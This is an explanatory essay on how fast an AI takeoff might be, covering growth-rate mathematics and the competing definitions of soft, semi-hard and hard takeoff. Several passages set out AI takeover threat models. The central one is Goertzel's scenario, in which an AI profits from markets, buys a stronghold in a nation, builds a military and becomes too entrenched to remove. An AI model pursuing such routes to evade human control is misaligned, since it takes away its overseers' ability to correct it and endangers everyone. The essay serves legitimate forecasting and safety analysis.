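# Soft and hard takeoff: what growth rates say about the speed of a technological singularity

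## The technological singularity and the arithmetic of growth

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine-driven technological change outruns people's ability to predict or control it. In most versions of the idea, the change comes from artificial intelligence (AI) good enough to do the research that produces better AI. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, or to the economy such AI makes possible. A soft takeoff lasts years to decades, and a hard one lasts minutes to months. Much of the argument over which to expect rests on how quickly AI capability, the stock of automated factories, or the whole economy would double. Most of the arithmetic involved is no harder than compound interest, but it includes one equation whose solution can become infinite in a finite time.

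### Where the idea came from

The earliest known use of the word "singularity" for technology is a single sentence in a memorial article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, and wrote that the world seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He did not elaborate, and the sentence does not mention thinking machines.

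The idea that a good enough machine could design a better one came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he argued that an "explosion" would follow. The better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

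In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later supplied the step that makes this a chain. He argues that a machine more intelligent than people can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. If people designed the machine, then it can design something more intelligent than itself, and similar reasoning applies to its successor. The argument allows each step to take an afternoon or thirty years, so Chalmers had to stipulate the timing separately ("within decades", which he considered conservative).

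Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the technological singularity its name and the idea that it would come quickly. He recalled first using the term at a panel in 1982, and he used it in a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to quotations in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. In the *Omni* piece, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, past which "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". Vinge thought von Neumann had meant something slightly different by the term, namely technology so advanced that nobody could foresee the result, without the smarter-than-human mind that Vinge took to be the cause.

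Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. The essay describes the change as an "exponential runaway". An exponential never reaches a mathematical singularity, but Vinge was writing about the limits of foresight and used the mathematics mostly as a metaphor.

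The word has become looser since. Chalmers separates a loose sense (rapid change with unpredictable consequences), a very strict one (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a middle one (Good's intelligence explosion, with or without the infinity). In 2026 the heads of AI companies mostly seem to use the loose one. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), and in December said humanity was "on the eve" of it. Between those two statements, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival AI developer Anthropic, said the singularity was in its early stages in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026). It is hard to say who is right because the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, as Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is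 near*, but speed is easier to measure.

### Why the speed matters

When a new technology goes wrong, the harm continues until someone notices it, works out the cause, persuades other people and puts in a fix. A faster takeoff leaves less time for these steps. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, worries that AI which speeds up AI research would push capabilities ahead of safety research and of society's ability to understand and respond. The jumps from one model to the next would also get bigger, so developers might skip the moderately powerful systems whose failures could have taught them something. A company a few months ahead of its rivals could also gain a much larger advantage from that lead than before.

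Altman has come to accept a version of this. In the December interview that Sanders reports, he called for limits on how fast and how far AI systems may improve themselves, adding that this was a hard conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist". Vinge doubted that such limits would hold, since anyone who obeyed them would fall behind someone who didn't. But he thought people could still choose the initial conditions. Extra time gives people a chance to correct course, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and it does harm if the technology would have cured diseases in the meantime.

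### Growth rates, doubling times and distances

A growth rate, written g, is the proportion by which something rises per unit of time. Something that grows 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, and something that grows 100 percent a year, compounded annually, doubles in one year. If growth compounds continuously at a constant rate, the doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by g. Annual and continuous compounding give nearly the same doubling time at 3 percent, but at 100 percent continuous compounding shortens it from a year to a little over eight months, so readers need to know which convention a forecaster is using.

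Faster growth leaves less time to respond. Suppose a legislature needs two years to spot a problem and pass a law. If the thing it is regulating grows 3 percent a year, that thing will be about 6 percent larger by the time the law takes effect. If it doubles every year, it will be four times as large, and if it doubles every three months, 256 times as large.

The same growth rate can produce a short takeoff or a long one, depending on how much output has to grow. A tenfold rise takes 3.3 doublings and a thousandfold rise takes about ten. Those rises take 78 and 234 years at 3 percent a year, but 3.3 and 10 years at one doubling a year. So even if we know that AI output doubles every year, we can't calculate how long a takeoff lasts without also specifying where it starts and ends.

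People often mistake a change in the growth rate for speed. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If that pattern continues, a measure that grows at a steady 50 percent a month reaches tenfold first, in its sixth month, while the accelerating one gets there in its eighth. But the accelerating measure reaches a thousandfold in its fourteenth month and the steady one just after its seventeenth, so which process is faster depends on the size of the rise.

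A takeoff could also be dangerously fast without accelerating once it is under way. Ord observes that if AI simply made research run ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year, but the curve of progress would keep the same shape.

Growth rates are harder to apply to intelligence because it has no natural unit, unlike dollars or people. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved roughly exponentially when measured by those odds. A percentage growth rate for "AI capability" therefore means little without a stated scale.

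### Growth that feeds on itself

Growth rates change when the thing that grows also helps to produce the growth. Economists and AI forecasters often write this as

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the quantity of interest, such as AI capability, and dA/dt is the speed at which it is rising at a given moment. That speed is proportional to A raised to the power r. The constant k scales the speed, and the exponent r sets how strongly the current level of A feeds back into further progress.

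Suppose A doubles. If r = 1, the speed of improvement also doubles, so the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, the speed less than doubles, so the growth rate falls as A grows. A still rises forever, but more slowly than an exponential. If r is above 1, the speed more than doubles, so the growth rate climbs with A, the doubling times shrink, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and the curve is a hyperbola.

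When r = 2, k = 1 and A starts at 1, the equation becomes dA/dt = A². Under this equation, 1/A falls at a constant rate of 1 per unit of time. It starts at 1, so after time t it equals 1 − t, which makes A equal to 1/(1 − t). A reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. Each doubling takes half of the time remaining until t = 1, where the formula divides by zero.

The table compares this with smaller values of r, always starting from A = 1 with k = 1.

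| r | A at time t | Length of first three doublings | Time to tenfold | Time to thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1, 2, 4 | 9 | 999 |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 | 4.3 | 61 |
| 1 | e^t | 0.69 each | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

The constant k sets the time scale. The infinity in the bottom row is a year away if k is 1 per year and a century away if k is 1 per century. An exponent above 1 therefore determines the shape of the curve but not how long it takes to reach infinity.

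Chalmers describes a process that follows the bottom row exactly at each doubling. Suppose computer speeds double with every two years of designers' work, and AI systems running on those computers become the designers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, with the total time converging on four years. Chalmers credits this "speed explosion" to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who set it out in 1985. The scenario probably stops being believable around the tenth doubling, when the designers would have about 34 hours to invent, manufacture and install a new generation of processors.

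Ord shows that a growth rate can keep rising without leading to a singularity, though forecasters sometimes treat any rise as a sign that r is above 1 and a singularity lies ahead. The two go together under the power-law equation, but not under every equation. If the speed of improvement is instead proportional to A times the logarithm of A, growth outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. The measure that grew 10, 20 and 30 percent a month behaves similarly. Ord thinks this kind of growth is more likely for AI, because a true singularity would require the generation time, which is the time each trip round the feedback loop takes, to shrink to zero.

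### The infinity nobody expects

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes A will really become infinite, and Chalmers says physics rules it out. The model must fail by the date at which it predicts an infinite A, because some limiting effect that was too small to matter earlier will have come to dominate.

The predicted date of the best-known real example has just passed. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) reasoned that people who can communicate work together against nature, so a larger population might grow at a faster rate. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and found r to be almost exactly 2. Their curve reached infinity at 2026.87, or November 2026, give or take five and a half years. They chose Friday the 13th, which was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human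 Population and CO2 Emissions*. In *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, Shendruk (2026) calculates that the formula implied a doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

The predicted doomsday passed with a little over 8 billion people alive, which would not have surprised von Foerster. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads von Foerster's paper as tongue-in-cheek, and the closing pages of that paper do propose a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady.

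Yakovenko, using better data, finds that population followed a hyperbola heading for infinity in 2030 from about 1700 to 2000, then fell below the curve. His own fit now has population peaking in 2030, a forecast that also deserves some caution. He finds that growth before 1700 followed a much slower curve, which reaches infinity in the year 3130. This undercuts the 1960 paper's calculation that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. On Yakovenko's curve, she would have been wrong by eleven centuries, because the Industrial Revolution had not happened yet.

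For a takeoff, how much growth a hyperbolic curve correctly predicts before it fails matters more than the impossibility of the infinity at its end. In the worked example, a model that breaks down at t = 0.999 has already correctly predicted a thousandfold rise. Human population grew roughly tenfold along its hyperbola, from 0.58 billion in the 1690s to about 6 billion in 2000, a rise that took three centuries.

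## Soft, semi-hard and hard takeoff defined by elapsed time

A tenfold rise over three centuries is too slow to count as a hard takeoff, but writers on AI disagree about where the boundaries lie for shorter periods. Most of them define takeoff speed by how long AI takes to get from one level of capability to a higher one. The lower level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost.

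The speed of a takeoff is separate from how long AGI takes to arrive, so someone can expect both a long wait and a hard takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs into three classes, thought that human-level AI might be as much as a century away but that superhuman AI would probably follow shortly afterwards, according to the researcher Brian Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering.

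### The published bands

The simplest scheme, found on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, divides takeoffs into soft (years or decades) and hard (minutes, days or months). A takeoff might be soft because the AI's learning method is too demanding for the hardware, or because the AI has to learn from real-world events that unfold in real time. The scheme has no category between the two, so an eighteen-month takeoff could be classed as either, depending on whether it is counted in months or years.

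Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he didn't rule out a slow one. His "fast" and "slow" don't match LessWrong's "hard" and "soft", because his moderate class includes both a four-month takeoff, which LessWrong calls hard, and a five-year takeoff, which LessWrong calls soft.

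Bostrom cared about these classes because they affect how people could respond. A slow takeoff would give governments time to react and let developers test each system before building a more powerful one. A fast takeoff offers "scant opportunities for humans to deliberate", so the outcome depends on preparations already made. Ben Goertzel, who works on building AGI, quotes that passage in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015) and complains that it assumes a bad outcome. His complaint is reasonable, since a fast takeoff could still turn out well.

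Another scheme classes takeoffs under one year as hard, those over ten years as soft, and those from one to ten years as something in between. The technology blog NextBigFuture reported these bands in connection with a survey, which appears to be a chart by Tomasik on Reducing Suffering. Tomasik compiled it in a few hours from views he already knew, and he warns that the sample is not random. The chart plots forecasters' expectations against their years of experience with commercial software. It has no year bands and uses "hard" to mean too fast for response or competition. The year bands probably came from somewhere else, so they are a convenient convention rather than a finding about what experts think.

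The closest match in serious forecasting work is in Tom Davidson's study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. If training AGI would take about 10^31 computer operations with the algorithms of 2020, Davidson would put about 40 percent on a takeoff of under one year, 70 percent on under three years and 90 percent on under ten. He doesn't name these cut-offs, but on NextBigFuture's bands they give a 40 percent chance of a hard takeoff, 50 percent of one in between and 10 percent of a soft one. His central guess is a far larger training requirement, 10^36 operations, which makes for slower takeoffs.

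An expert survey from the same period as Bostrom's book used yet another set of intervals. Respondents estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and within thirty years. The median estimates were 10 percent and 75 percent, according to Reducing Suffering. Most of the durations that people argue about fall between two and thirty years, so the answers can't distinguish a three-year takeoff from a twenty-five-year one.

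### Goertzel's semi-hard takeoff

Goertzel argued for a category between soft and hard takeoff in a blog post, *Semihard Takeoff* (Goertzel, 2014). He started from the "FOOM" scenario, in which an AI goes from harmlessly subhuman to superhuman in five minutes or some similarly short time. It might do this by repeatedly rewriting its own code, getting better at rewriting each time, or by taking over extra hardware. Goertzel and Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, had already argued that an intelligence explosion was probable. But he saw FOOM as only a very fast version of such an explosion, which he thought could take years.

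He doubts a five-minute takeoff because people watching the machine would probably notice if a subhuman AI started ordering a lot of hardware, using the network oddly or showing unfamiliar patterns of memory use. This argument is the weakest part of the post. A reader replied that AI systems often run for months, that researchers go home at night, and that developers who want an explosion won't pull the plug. Noticing also takes time, and a log that somebody reads in the morning is little help against a five-minute takeoff. The point about hardware is stronger if the AI needs new machines, which someone has to build and deliver, but an AI with money could rent existing ones by the hour.

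The rest of the argument does not depend on anyone watching the AI. Goertzel thinks an AI that wanted power would consider a sudden attempt to take over the world too risky unless it were already massively superhuman. An AI of roughly human ability would do better to get rich first. By connecting itself closely to statistical software and financial databases, it could spot market patterns that human traders miss. It could then spend the profits on a stronghold in some "easily-bought nation", pay and educate people there to work for it, and continue researching how to make itself smarter.

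Goertzel imagines Azerbaijan's leaders selling out to a highly successful AI futures trader. The country then sells software, patents inventions, makes money on the markets and builds a military for self-defence, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Goertzel doubts that the United States would risk a world war by bombing a peaceful country for getting rich. So the AI can keep improving there at its own pace until it is far beyond human level.

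The AI may not have to plan any of this. Once early AGI systems can do useful work, companies and governments will push hard to use them everywhere, for money and prestige. Goertzel expects that removing such a system would then be infeasible, and that the institutions around it would help it grow. He thinks the most obvious danger in these years comes from people, because an AI that still needs human help will bargain with them, and some of them will want things that are terrible for everyone else.

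All of this assumes that an AI near human level needs money, machines and helpers to get much smarter. If it could reach a vastly superhuman level by reworking its software over a weekend, it would have little need for Azerbaijan's resources. J. Storrs Hall and Ramez Naam doubt that self-improvement could happen that fast, and Max More expects slow human systems to hold back even very fast machines, but the post doesn't settle the question.

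Goertzel's post also gives two different durations. He describes a semi-hard takeoff as one in which an AI takes "a few years" to go from slightly below human level to massively superhuman. Later, he imagines an AI that takes five years to get from a toddler's level to an adult's and five more to become superhuman, and says that even this would be a FOOM on the scale of human history. The second scenario takes longer partly because it starts much lower. Goertzel uses it to show that a decade is short by historical standards, so "a few years" is the better guide to what he means by semi-hard. He was vaguer in 2015, when he expected the gap between human-level AI and a singularity to be significantly less than 16 years.

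He preferred a semi-hard takeoff but also thought a hard one was possible. According to quotations collected by Reducing Suffering, he had said so in 2010, though he declined to estimate the odds, and in 2011 he wrote that AI systems based on OpenCog, his own design, very likely had the properties needed for a hard takeoff.

### Takeoff defined by the ability to steer

An earlier definition that Goertzel co-wrote doesn't depend on a fixed number of years. In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* (2007), Bugaj and Goertzel described a soft takeoff as one whose pace "permits ongoing human interaction during the ascent". People could teach the AI, see how it behaved and correct it as it became more intelligent. A hard takeoff would leave no chance for this, so much would depend on the AI's values at launch. They mention guesses that range from a few milliseconds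 to months for the length of a hard takeoff.

This definition compares how fast the AI improves with how fast people can correct it. If the takeoff lasts for a time T and people need a time R to get from the first sign of trouble to a working fix, they can complete about T/R fixes one after another.

In a takeoff that lasts three years, a company that can find and fix a fault in two months has time for 18 corrections. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law has time for one, and governments that need five years to negotiate a treaty don't have time to finish. The same takeoff is therefore soft for the company's engineers and hard for the diplomats.

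R gets shorter if a government has already drafted the law and agreed on what will trigger it. T gets longer if developers deliberately hold the AI back, which Bugaj and Goertzel call a controlled ascent. In an uncontrolled ascent, the AI happens to improve slowly enough without being held back. If people learn to respond faster, a takeoff that would have been hard can be soft even if it takes the same amount of time. A takeoff that lasts for years can still be hard, because a few years may easily be too little time for a whole society to react.

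A large T/R doesn't guarantee control, because people also need the power to impose a correction. In Goertzel's Azerbaijan scenario, the rest of the world has years to see what is happening but can't easily stop the AI, because a nuclear-armed state is protecting it.

### One takeoff of three years

Suppose AI reaches human level in January 2030 and far exceeds humanity's combined intellectual abilities by January 2033. During those three years, AI systems do most of the research on their successors, and each generation improves faster than the last. Several companies stay within a few months of one another, and their products spread through medicine, manufacturing, finance and government, while legislatures need two years to pass a law.

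The table applies each definition to this history, including two that don't rely mainly on time. Bess's *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020) describes a soft takeoff as slower and more incremental, producing fairly stable machines that don't go through exponential cycles of self-improvement. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* calls a takeoff soft when many sectors of society adapt together to small advances in AI, and harder when a single project races ahead.

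| Definition | What decides the label | Label for this takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Elapsed time | Soft |
| Bostrom | Elapsed time | Moderate |
| NextBigFuture | Elapsed time | In between |
| Goertzel | A few years, with human institutions involved | Semi-hard |
| Bugaj and Goertzel | Whether people can interact with the AI as it improves | Soft for a company, barely soft for a legislature |
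| Bess | Pace, and cycles of self-improvement | Hard, if the cycles decide it |
| Tomasik | Whether many sectors advance together | Soft |

Two people could agree on every event in this history and still disagree about whether the takeoff was soft. They could also both predict a "soft takeoff" and mean different things. Someone using Bess's definition would be predicting that AI won't improve itself exponentially, while LessWrong's definition allows exponential self-improvement as long as it takes a few years.

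Small changes to the story would change some labels but not others. If one company did all the work in secret, Tomasik's label would become "harder" but Bostrom's would stay "moderate". If the same events took ten months, LessWrong's label would change from soft to hard, and Bostrom's would still be "moderate".

### Where the clock starts and stops

The example was easy to time because it came with two dates, but in practice there is no agreed starting point. LessWrong's definition runs from "a certain threshold of capability", often human level, to the point at which the AI is superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilisation. The soft and hard bands apparently came before any written definition of the interval they measure. An older version of the entry, LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, has the same two bands but describes a takeoff only as a future point at which AGI becomes considerably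 powerful.

*Superintelligence 6* describes four points on Bostrom's curve. AI first reaches human level, then a "crossover", after which most of its further improvement comes from its own work. Later, a single system becomes as capable as all of human civilisation, and finally it reaches strong superintelligence. Bostrom measures the takeoff from human level, and measuring from the crossover instead would give a shorter takeoff.

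It is hard to date when AI reaches human level, because AI doesn't catch up with people at everything at once. If takeoff is timed from when AI matches people at every task, AI will already be far ahead at most of them and may have little further to go before superintelligence. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* describes the extreme case, in which a machine that already has superhuman speed and memory becomes superintelligent as soon as its quality of thought reaches human level. On that view, takeoff takes no time, even if reaching human level took decades.

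Davidson defines takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks AI could do. It starts when AI could do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their share of output in 2020, and ends when it could do all of them. His report for Open Philanthropy estimates the gap in capability between those two points, then simulates how quickly AI would cross it. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years if AGI arrives before 2100. Davidson treats the step from AGI to superintelligence separately, and his best guess is that it would take less than a year unless people chose to go slower.

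By those two estimates, the same AI's takeoff is soft or hard depending on the starting point used to measure it. It lasts about four years from 20 percent of tasks to superintelligence, which is soft by LessWrong's definition, but less than a year from AGI to superintelligence, which is hard.

The choice of end point causes a similar problem. Davidson separates a capabilities takeoff, which concerns what AI can do, from an impact takeoff, which concerns how quickly its effects grow. A hospital, for example, may take years to adopt a system that could already do the work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Elapsed time could therefore differ greatly depending on whether it is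 measured to capability or to automation, though the 69-year gap isn't a forecast of takeoff length and the median dates may well be out of date.

Some forecasters therefore use economic measures instead of capability thresholds. One proposal is to track how quickly autonomous AI's share of economic activity rises, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff by the growth of world output. But better definitions would resolve only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

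### Why "continuous" does not mean "slow"

Forecasters often call a takeoff "continuous" when they mean that it won't be hard. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* lists "slow", "soft" and "gradual" as other names for the same family of views, but warns that "continuous" doesn't have its mathematical meaning here, since a continuous function can describe even a hard takeoff.

In mathematics, a continuous curve is one without jumps. An AI capability that doubled smoothly every day would be continuous, yet it would rise a thousandfold in ten days. A takeoff can also be discontinuous but soft, if capability doubles overnight after a single discovery and the rest of the rise takes twenty years.

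In forecasting, "continuous" progress usually means progress close to what people would have expected from past trends. It can still be fast, since the trend may already be steep. Whether progress counts as continuous also depends on which past period the forecaster uses. Someone in 1800 who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated the technological progress of the nineteenth.

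In Davidson's framework, progress is continuous but can be very fast. AGI comes from improving and scaling up existing methods, without a new paradigm. The main quantity is "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the software. One operation with 2025 software, for example, might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. Davidson would give a takeoff of under a year about a 40 percent chance if AGI needed the smaller amount of training.

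Two takeoffs of the same length, both without jumps, can also give people very different amounts of warning. Suppose a capability rises a thousandfold in three years. If it grows exponentially, it is up tenfold after one year and a hundredfold after two. If it follows the hyperbola of the r = 2 equation, it has only tripled after two years. It reaches tenfold in the thirty-third month and rises the remaining hundredfold in less than four months. After two years, someone watching the hyperbolic takeoff would have seen nothing very alarming and would have one year left, which is less time than a legislature needs to respond.

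Progress that is smooth inside a laboratory can also look abrupt from outside. If a company's best system doubled in capability every month but the company released a new version only every six months, each release would be 64 times as capable as the one before.

### One project or many

LessWrong defines a hard takeoff as fast and abrupt, and also as "local", which here means that a single AI or project pulls far ahead of everyone else. Fast takeoffs are often local, because a project that improves very quickly gives its rivals little time to catch up, but neither property requires the other.

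The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world, as *Superintelligence 6* notes. He has nevertheless argued that machine intelligence could make the whole economy double within months. The takeoff he describes would be fast but spread across many firms and machines. In Goertzel's Azerbaijan scenario, by contrast, a single AI takes years to gain its power in one country.

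The danger differs between these two cases. In Hanson's, people have little time, but many of them can respond with capable AI of their own, and no one project can dictate to the rest. The Azerbaijan case gives people plenty of time, but by the end of it they may have nothing that can match the AI. We therefore can't tell from the number of years alone whether several AI developers would still be competing or one would already have won.

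## Takeoff defined by the growth of world output

Paul Christiano's definition of takeoff speed uses only figures for world output, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year, so applying it doesn't require dating the arrival of human-level AI. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The takeoff is fast if output doubles within a year without an earlier four-year doubling.

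Christiano chose output because much faster growth is one of the simplest effects of extremely powerful AI to observe. He thought it would be a good indicator of the other effects, including large military advantages. He also thought that disagreements about takeoff were mostly about the years before superintelligence. If takeoff is slow in his sense, weaker AI will have already transformed the world by the time superintelligence arrives, whereas if it is fast, the world may still look fairly normal then.

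Christiano expected a slow takeoff for two reasons. First, a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so it tends to come first, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a great deal. Second, investors have a motive to fund the worse version. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could probably have raised half as much to train one that would only make enormous profits. He therefore expected growth to pass through about 50 percent a year on its way to 100 percent, and guessed that the two would be years apart, rather than months or decades.

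"Slow" is a confusing word for this. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year. The shortest doubling of world output in the historical figures in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) took 15 years and ended in 1977, a growth rate of under 5 percent a year. A slow takeoff would therefore begin with growth about four times as fast as during that doubling, and then speed up. One forum post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, predicts that people will take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is a long way off.

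### Three paths for world output

Suppose world output has been growing 3 percent a year and now stands at 100. The table gives output at the end of each year on three made-up paths, with that year's growth in brackets.

| Year | Steady acceleration | Sudden jump | Late takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 (3%) | 103 (3%) | 103 (3%) |
| 2 | 108 (5%) | 106 (3%) | 106 (3%) |
| 3 | 117 (8%) | 109 (3%) | 109 (3%) |
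| 4 | 131 (12%) | 113 (3%) | 114 (4%) |
| 5 | 154 (18%) | 116 (3%) | 118 (4%) |
| 6 | 196 (27%) | 119 (3%) | 124 (5%) |
| 7 | 274 (40%) | 123 (3%) | 130 (5%) |
| 8 | 439 (60%) | 246 (100%) | AI takes control |
| 9 | 878 (100%) | 492 (100%) | |

The steady acceleration is a slow takeoff because output more than doubles over years 4 to 7, from 117 to 274, before the first one-year doubling begins at the start of year 9. It would still hardly feel slow to people living through it, since the economy becomes almost nine times as large in nine years.

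The sudden jump, in which growth goes straight from 3 percent to yearly doubling, should count as a fast takeoff, but whether it does depends on what "before" means. Output rises from 113 to 246 over the four years from the start of year 5 to the end of year 8, so it more than doubles. If the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts, it comes too late and the takeoff is fast. If it only has to finish before the one-year doubling ends, the takeoff is slow. Assuming smooth growth within each year, the first four-year doubling finishes about seven weeks before the end of year 8, because it includes three extra years of 3 percent growth.

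The same thing happens on almost any growth path. Every one-year doubling is the last year of a four-year interval, and if output also grew in the first three years, a four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling does. Under the second reading, nearly every takeoff would therefore be slow, even one that happened overnight, so Christiano presumably meant the first reading.

People have used both readings. The research group AI Impacts used the first in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), which reports only two historical cases in which output doubled without an earlier doubling that took up to four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled in 4,000 years or less, and something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The estimates for those periods are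 very rough. By this test the Industrial Revolution was slow, although it is one of the jumps on which Robin Hanson bases his forecasts of much faster growth.

A 2022 question on the forecasting site Metaculus uses the second reading. The answer is yes as long as world output finishes doubling over eight years before it finishes doubling over two, a condition that almost any route to a two-year doubling would meet. Forecasters put the chance at 61 percent. *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018), also on Metaculus, uses Christiano's own wording and stood at 57 percent in April 2025. That wording doesn't specify what "before" means, so the 221 people who answered may have been forecasting different things.

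Christiano's definition does not classify the late-takeover path as slow or fast, because growth never exceeds 5 percent and neither the four-year nor the one-year doubling happens while people are in charge. If the AI then rebuilds the solar system within days and that counts as output, the takeoff becomes fast. But the AI could have taken all seven years to go from human level to being able to take over, which would be a soft takeoff by elapsed time. People waiting for a four-year doubling as a warning would never have seen one.

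### Measuring what AI could do

Davidson considers several measures based on output in his report before settling on a different kind. One is the ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a takeoff fast if it includes ratios of 4 or more and slow if the ratios are 2 or less. On the steady path above, a 23-year doubling is followed by doublings of about 6.1, 1.7 and 1.1 years, so the ratios are 3.9, 3.5 and 1.6. The first ratio is just below Davidson's threshold for a fast takeoff, even though the path is well within Christiano's definition of slow. Davidson's best guess is that the real transition will include a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, though he puts more than a 20 percent chance on a ratio above 8.

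He also uses the time it takes annual growth to rise from 5 percent to 20 percent, the rate at which he expects people to struggle to keep up. That takes about four years on the steady path and no time in the sudden jump. AI could improve explosively without either measure showing it, if something else held output down.

Davidson therefore concentrates on the time between AI that could "readily" automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. AI could readily automate a task if employers would profit from reorganising their work around it and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone doing those tasks.

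The 20 percent starting point is fairly arbitrary, as Open Philanthropy acknowledges in its summary. Davidson thought 5 percent too low because AI might reach it through one or two successes, such as driving, and 50 percent too high because AI might already be transforming the world by then. Automating 20 percent of tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since about half of the world's $100 trillion of output went to labour.

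Davidson estimates the length of a takeoff from how much more effective compute AI needs and how fast effective compute grows. His best guess is that training AI able to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20 percent of them, although anything from ten times to 100 million times seems plausible to him. If effective compute grows about threefold a year, crossing that gap takes eight years. Modeling investment more carefully raises the estimate to 12 years, and letting AI do part of the research and other work lowers it to five. When Davidson runs the model many times with different assumptions, the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years. Takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

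Davidson then adjusts these results by eye for things the model leaves out, such as delays in deploying AI. His median stays at three years, but the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile widens to between 0.3 and 20 years. That range includes both hard and soft takeoffs, so the median alone is weak evidence for either.

All these figures describe a capability takeoff, and the impact takeoff can be slower or faster. If regulation and safety worries kept capable AI out of most workplaces and eased gradually over several decades, a fast capability takeoff would produce a slow impact takeoff. If more advanced AI were quicker to adopt, the impact takeoff would be faster than the capability takeoff. In Davidson's extreme example, which is close to the late-takeover path, regulation blocks nearly all of AI's economic effects until a hostile AI seizes power. He thinks impact probably matters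 more than capability but is harder to forecast.

### Whether output would give any warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has argued since the 2000s that takeoff will be sudden, expects roughly the late-takeover path. In an online debate with Christiano about the 2018 essay in September 2021, he said he expected growth to stay around 5 percent a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He objects to Christiano's definition because useful AI might not show up in output, and because the AI that matters might not have predecessors that are nearly as good.

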